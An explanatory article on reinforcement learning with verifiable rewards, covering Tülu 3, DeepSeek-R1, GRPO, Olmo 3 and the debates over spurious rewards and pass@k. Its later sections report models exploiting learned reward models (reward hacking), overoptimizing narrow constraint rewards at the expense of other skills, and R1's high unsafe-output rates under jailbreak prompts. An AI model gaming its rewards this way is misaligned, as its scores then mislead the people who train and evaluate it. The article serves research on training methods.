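A reward model can misjudge unfamiliar text in a way that a program comparing two numbers can't. Another response in the paper's appendix claims to contain the letter "e" 14 times, but it contains 15. A reward model might well accept the claim, but a program that counts letters would detect the error. *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture on the website of Lambert's textbook, *RLHF Book*, argues that math and code give unambiguous rewards and so avoid the reward hacking of older methods.

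Tülu 3's reward is unambiguous, but it measures something narrower than what the developers want. A response to the baker problem, whose answer is 14, can reach that number through two mistakes that cancel out and still earn the reward of 10. A correct response that ends "14 rolls, enough for 7 people" earns nothing, because the checker takes the last number, 7, as the answer. Rejections of correct answers were common enough to matter. When the team scored MATH by looking only for the standard closing phrase, some models scored up to 10 points lower than with the three-part search.

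Other qualities are not measured at all. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists side effects that can accompany the gains. For example, models can become less likely to decline to answer, and their confidence can become a less reliable guide to their accuracy.

AI2 built IFEval-OOD to test how far instruction-following skill extends beyond IFEval. It has 52 constraints that do not appear in IFEval, such as ending every sentence with an emoji or starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. The final 8B model scores 82.4 on IFEval and 24.3 on IFEval-OOD.

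This gap existed before RLVR. After SFT, the same model scored 72.8 on IFEval and 17.6 on IFEval-OOD, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has a similar gap, with 80.6 and 26.1. Lambert and colleagues suspect that models with high IFEval scores have generally overfitted to its 25 types of constraint, though the new constraints may also be harder. RLVR raised the 8B model's IFEval score by 1.3 points and its IFEval-OOD score by only 0.4.

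Gains in mathematics transferred better. On DeepMind Mathematics, an unseen benchmark, the 8B model's score rose from 33.0 to 35.4 during RLVR, a larger gain than on MATH. A likely reason is that a model usually has to reason correctly to get the right number, while it can learn to satisfy 25 kinds of constraint one by one.

### What was new

The Tülu 3 paper introduced the name RLVR but not the method. It calls RLVR a simplified form of earlier approaches, and Lambert writes that updating a model according to whether its answer is correct is "almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning." Latent Space's *The RLVR Revolution*, a 2025 podcast interview with Lambert, nevertheless introduces RLVR as "first proposed" in the paper.

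Several groups had already applied the idea to language models. STaR (2022) used known answers to select good reasoning written by the model, trained the model on it, and repeated the process. TRICE (2023) trained on many lines of reasoning per question to make correct answers more likely. VinePPO (2024) was the closest to Tülu 3's method, using a variant of PPO and a binary reward for correct answers on GSM8K and MATH, two datasets AI2 also used. Other researchers had rewarded models for code that ran correctly. Two months before Tülu 3 came out, OpenAI announced o1, which Lambert counts among the first models to use this kind of training successfully.

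AI2's method is simpler than most of these. It uses standard PPO and learns from new responses throughout training, whereas STaR alternates between collecting responses and finetuning on them. The team also extended the reward from mathematics to instruction following, although the gains transferred least there. Perhaps more important, the team used RLVR as one stage in training a general assistant. Some earlier projects had improved mathematics or code at the expense of other skills, while Tülu 3's average score held steady or rose at all three sizes. The open release lets others repeat this stage and study its effects.

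The team originally planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". Lambert explains that the name would have suited mathematics, where a problem has one known answer, but not code or constraints, where a program can accept many different responses without a reference answer.

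## The spread of verifiable rewards to Olmo and reasoning models

AI2 trained Tülu 3's 405B model on about 139,000 responses during RLVR. In January 2025, the month AI2 released the model, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a training run that used more than five million. Training against checkable answers, which had been a finishing step in Tülu 3, then became the main way to build reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer.

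### o1, DeepSeek-R1 and the question of credit

OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024 but did not publish its recipe. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published DeepSeek's recipe in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started from the company's 671-billion-parameter base model and skipped SFT. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and a program rewarded correct answers and the use of tags to mark off the reasoning. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 responses each. Responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first, and later twice that.

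During training, DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American high school mathematics competition. Its responses grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this.

However, R1-Zero was awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and scored 46.6 on IFEval, below the base model's 58.6. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added SFT before and after a first round of RL, then ran a second round of RL that also used reward models for helpfulness and safety. R1 scored 83.3 on IFEval and 79.8% on AIME.

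Tülu 3 has no documented influence on R1. The R1 paper does not cite Tülu 3, and it credits Junxiao Song, a DeepSeek employee, with proposing the company's RL algorithm and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics. DeepSeek had published that algorithm in early 2024, months before Tülu 3 was released. Tülu 3's clearest contribution to later work is the name RLVR, which researchers now also use for R1's kind of training. R1 did more than Tülu 3 to popularize the method. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who calls R1 "quite influential" among other researchers.

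### How GRPO replaces the value model

DeepSeek's algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It does without PPO's value model, which is usually about as large as the policy and hard to train, since half a response often doesn't show whether the final answer will be right. Instead, GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

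$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy generates eight responses to a problem and two are correct. Each correct response gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The advantage of each correct response is then (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and that of each wrong one is about −0.58. GRPO makes the tokens of the correct responses more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, and it limits the size of each update, as PPO does.

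Because GRPO has no value model, it penalizes the correct steps in a failed solution along with the mistake. If all eight responses to a problem are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. The training problems therefore must be roughly the right difficulty for the model.

### From OLMo 2 to Olmo 3

AI2 applied the Tülu 3 recipe to its own Olmo models, whose pretraining data is public, unlike Llama's. OLMo 2 used the same kind of AI-judged preference pairs as Tülu 3, and its verifiable rewards centered on mathematics. Olmo 3 followed in November 2025 and Olmo 3.1 in December. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the "Think" models go through the same three stages as Tülu 3, but that AI2 changed each one.

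For SFT, the 32B model trained on about 2.25 million examples with thinking traces, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Most of the traces came from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, so Olmo 3 learned much of its reasoning by imitating models already trained to reason. The traces are public, but the training data for the models that wrote them is not. Tülu 3 had the same limitation in its use of GPT-4o.

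For DPO, AI2 used "delta learning", which relies on the difference in quality between two responses rather than on how good the better one is. Qwen3 32B wrote each chosen response and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one, with no judge to compare them. AI2 tested the idea on a development version of the 7B model that averaged 70.3. More SFT on the chosen responses alone lowered the average to 64.5, probably because they were no better than the examples the model had already seen. DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9.

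For RL, the team collected about 105,000 prompts and gave each domain its own check:

- **Mathematics:** a program compares the answer with the known one, allowing for different ways of writing it.
- **Code:** the program has to pass test cases.
- **Instruction following:** the response has to satisfy every constraint in the prompt.
- **Chat:** Qwen3 32B scores the response from 0 to 1, sometimes with a reference answer to compare it against.

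The chat scores stretch the word "verifiable", since a language model's opinion is close to the learned reward that RLVR was meant to replace.

The algorithm, which AI2 calls OlmoRL, is a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the earlier example would be +0.75 and −0.25. Dividing gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves, because their standard deviations are small. OlmoRL discards groups in which all rewards are equal and draws new ones until the batch is full.

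Long reasoning also shifted computing power from training to generating responses. Tülu 3's 405B run used most of its GPUs for training. The 32B Olmo run used 160 GPUs to generate responses and 64 to train on them. Responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens, so the training GPUs still spent three-quarters of their time waiting for them.

### How much of the gain came from RL

Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which was trained by extending the Olmo 3 RL run from 750 to 2,300 steps, scores far higher than OLMo 2 32B Instruct on almost every benchmark. IFBench, in the table below, tests instruction following like IFEval but with different constraints.

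| | OLMo 2 Instruct | Olmo 3 after SFT | After DPO | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3.1 Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 4.6 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.9 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 10.6 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench | 36.4 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 38.0 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

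On AIME 2024, about 69 of the 76 points gained came by the end of SFT, and RL added fewer than five. The SFT score combines the effects of the new base model and the distilled traces. OLMo 2 was also pretrained with a context window of only 4,096 tokens, too short for most of Olmo 3's reasoning. On IFBench, by contrast, SFT and DPO together left the score slightly below OLMo 2's, and RL then doubled it. However, some of the RL prompts used constraints from IFBench's training set, so the test may be more familiar to Olmo 3 than it looks.

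How much of the improvement comes from RL also depends on what the model learned in earlier stages. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, which answers without a thinking trace, scored 12.7 on AIME 2024 after SFT, 35.2 after DPO and 67.8 after RL. RL added more than 30 points, compared with fewer than five for the Think model. But AI2 found that the Instruct recipe worked better when it started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, so RL may partly have restored skills that the second round of SFT had suppressed.

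The original 32B Think model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs, including nine days of post-training. Ettinger and colleagues estimate the cost at $2.75 million, at $2 per GPU-hour. This excludes the extra RL for version 3.1, which ran for 21 more days on 224 GPUs. At the same price, that would add about $226,000, or 8% of the original cost. AI2 stopped that run because it lacked computing power, although scores were still rising.

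### Why random rewards sometimes work

According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that RLVR made models such as Qwen2.5-Math substantially more accurate even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. This result cast doubt on many RLVR papers. If it holds, a higher score after RLVR is not enough to show that the model improved because correct answers were rewarded.

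Wu and colleagues blame contamination, having found that Qwen 2.5 could complete many MATH test problems from memory. They argue that the model has already seen the answers and that almost any RL helps it recall them. They tested three kinds of bad reward: a coin flip, a reward for every wrong answer, and a reward for matching an incorrect answer that the model gave most often.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* looks for the mechanism inside the model and claims that certain layers switch the model from reasoning to recall. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RLVR and right afterward. This is a weak test of leakage, because it also counts questions that the model learned to solve for any other reason.

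*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes instead that clipping, which limits the size of updates, has an effect of its own. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, but clipped updates can still change how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The paper's training problems do not come from any source listed for Qwen2.5-Math, so its authors believe contamination is not involved. But they are relying on Alibaba's list, because outsiders can't search the data itself.

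AI2 built Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a set of models trained with RL directly from the 7B base model, partly to test whether gains from RL come from the rewards or from data the model had already seen. The team removed overlaps between its RL problems and both the pretraining data and the tests, then ran the training once with real rewards and once with random ones. With real rewards, AIME scores rose sharply in the first few hundred steps and slowly after that, while random rewards left benchmark scores flat or lower.

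This is what the contamination explanation predicts for a clean model, and it makes the gains from real rewards more believable. It doesn't settle why Qwen improved, because Olmo differs from Qwen in more than contamination. OlmoRL also uses a looser upper limit on updates than standard GRPO, so the clipping explanation could still be right for other setups. A direct test would be to add the leaked problems to Olmo's pretraining data and repeat the training with random rewards.

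Contamination also can't explain R1's main results. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 solved 75% of the problems on AIME 2025, which took place after R1 was trained. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model without this kind of large-scale reasoning training, solved 22%.

### Whether RL goes beyond the base model

Researchers also disagree about whether RLVR teaches new skills or makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. They study this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a base model solves a problem 5% of the time, 64 attempts will include a correct answer about 96% of the time. RL that raises the success rate to 80% makes the model much more useful but barely changes pass@64.

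*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that the reasoning RLVR-trained models produce was mostly already among the responses their base models could give. The range of problems a model can solve often shrinks as training continues. The six RLVR algorithms tested performed similarly. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger one, did add new reasoning patterns.

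DeepSeek's experiments support the point about distillation. Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after large-scale RL, while a Qwen model of the same size scored 72.6% after SFT on R1's responses. Guo and colleagues also say that V3's pretraining data contained a lot of reasoning, which let the base model produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Early RL runs on two smaller models did not improve AIME scores. AI2 found a similar pattern in two early Olmo base models. The one trained on too little reasoning data did not learn to write longer responses or to go back and check its work.

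The stricter claim, that the base model is an upper limit, is harder to defend. A language model gives almost any text a tiny probability, so a correct proof can be "in the distribution" and still never turn up in a million samples. If RL makes such a proof common, it has taught the model something in practical terms. Ettinger and colleagues also found that pass@32 on AIME rose during RL-Zero training, which they take as evidence that RL pushed the model beyond its initial abilities. This is a modest counterexample, since the gain could disappear at 1,000 samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can go beyond the base model if the training follows a curriculum, a planned order of problems that usually runs from easy to hard.

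In Olmo 3, DPO made the 7B model's outputs less random but raised pass@k on AIME for every k up to 32. Less random wording can therefore go together with a wider range of solved problems, so a drop in randomness alone is poor evidence for the related worry that post-training makes a model's answers less varied and leaves RL with fewer approaches to explore.

### Reward gaming and safety at larger scale

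DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in long runs. In R1's second RL round, it used preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking. It found that rewards were robust when they came from fixed rules or from a language model that compared a short answer with a known one. Neither method works for tasks like creative writing, where no single answer is correct.

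Olmo 3 shows that a fixed rule can still reward the wrong thing. When AI2 trained on IFEval-style constraints alone, AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose. Mixing in the other domains, including chat scored by an AI judge, largely prevented this. Training on the mixture also produced lower rewards in each domain than training on that domain alone, but benchmark scores were no worse. This suggests that part of the reward in the single-domain runs came from overoptimization.

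This may be why OlmoRL works without a KL penalty, whereas Tülu 3 produced gibberish with a weak one. Ettinger and colleagues say that removing the penalty did not cause overoptimization, but the 32B model's scores are less clear. During RL, its IFBench score doubled while its AlpacaEval score fell from 78.6 to 69.1, a trade-off much like that in the run on constraints alone.

The effect on safety varies even more. DeepSeek's tests found unsafe content in 25.2% of R1's responses to direct questions and 85.9% of its responses when jailbreak prompts were added, compared with 17.6% and 36.4% for DeepSeek-V3. The two models share a base but differ in all of their post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of verifiable rewards. R1's second RL round also included a safety reward. An external filter cut R1's jailbreak figure to 4.3%, but people who run the open weights themselves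 don't get that filter.

In Olmo 3 Think, the safety score instead rose, from 65.3 before RL to 83.6 at the end of the long run. None of the RL prompt categories was devoted to safety, so the cause of the rise isn't obvious. After SFT, the Think model scored 64.8 and the Instruct model 92.1, which suggests that the low starting score came from the thinking data rather than from RL.

### Open post-training in late 2026

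In a November 2026 talk at Cornell, Lambert described a further change in method. Developers train separate specialist models and then distill them into one. In the RL-Zero experiments, a single model trained on mathematics, code, instructions and chat together improved in every domain, but less in each than a model trained on that domain alone, which suggests a reason to train specialists first.

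Training several specialists also costs more than training one model, which fits Lambert's warning about access. AI2 is still releasing open work, including DR Tulu 2 in December 2026, the successor to a web-research project whose data it had reused in Olmo 3. It is also building a new Olmo.
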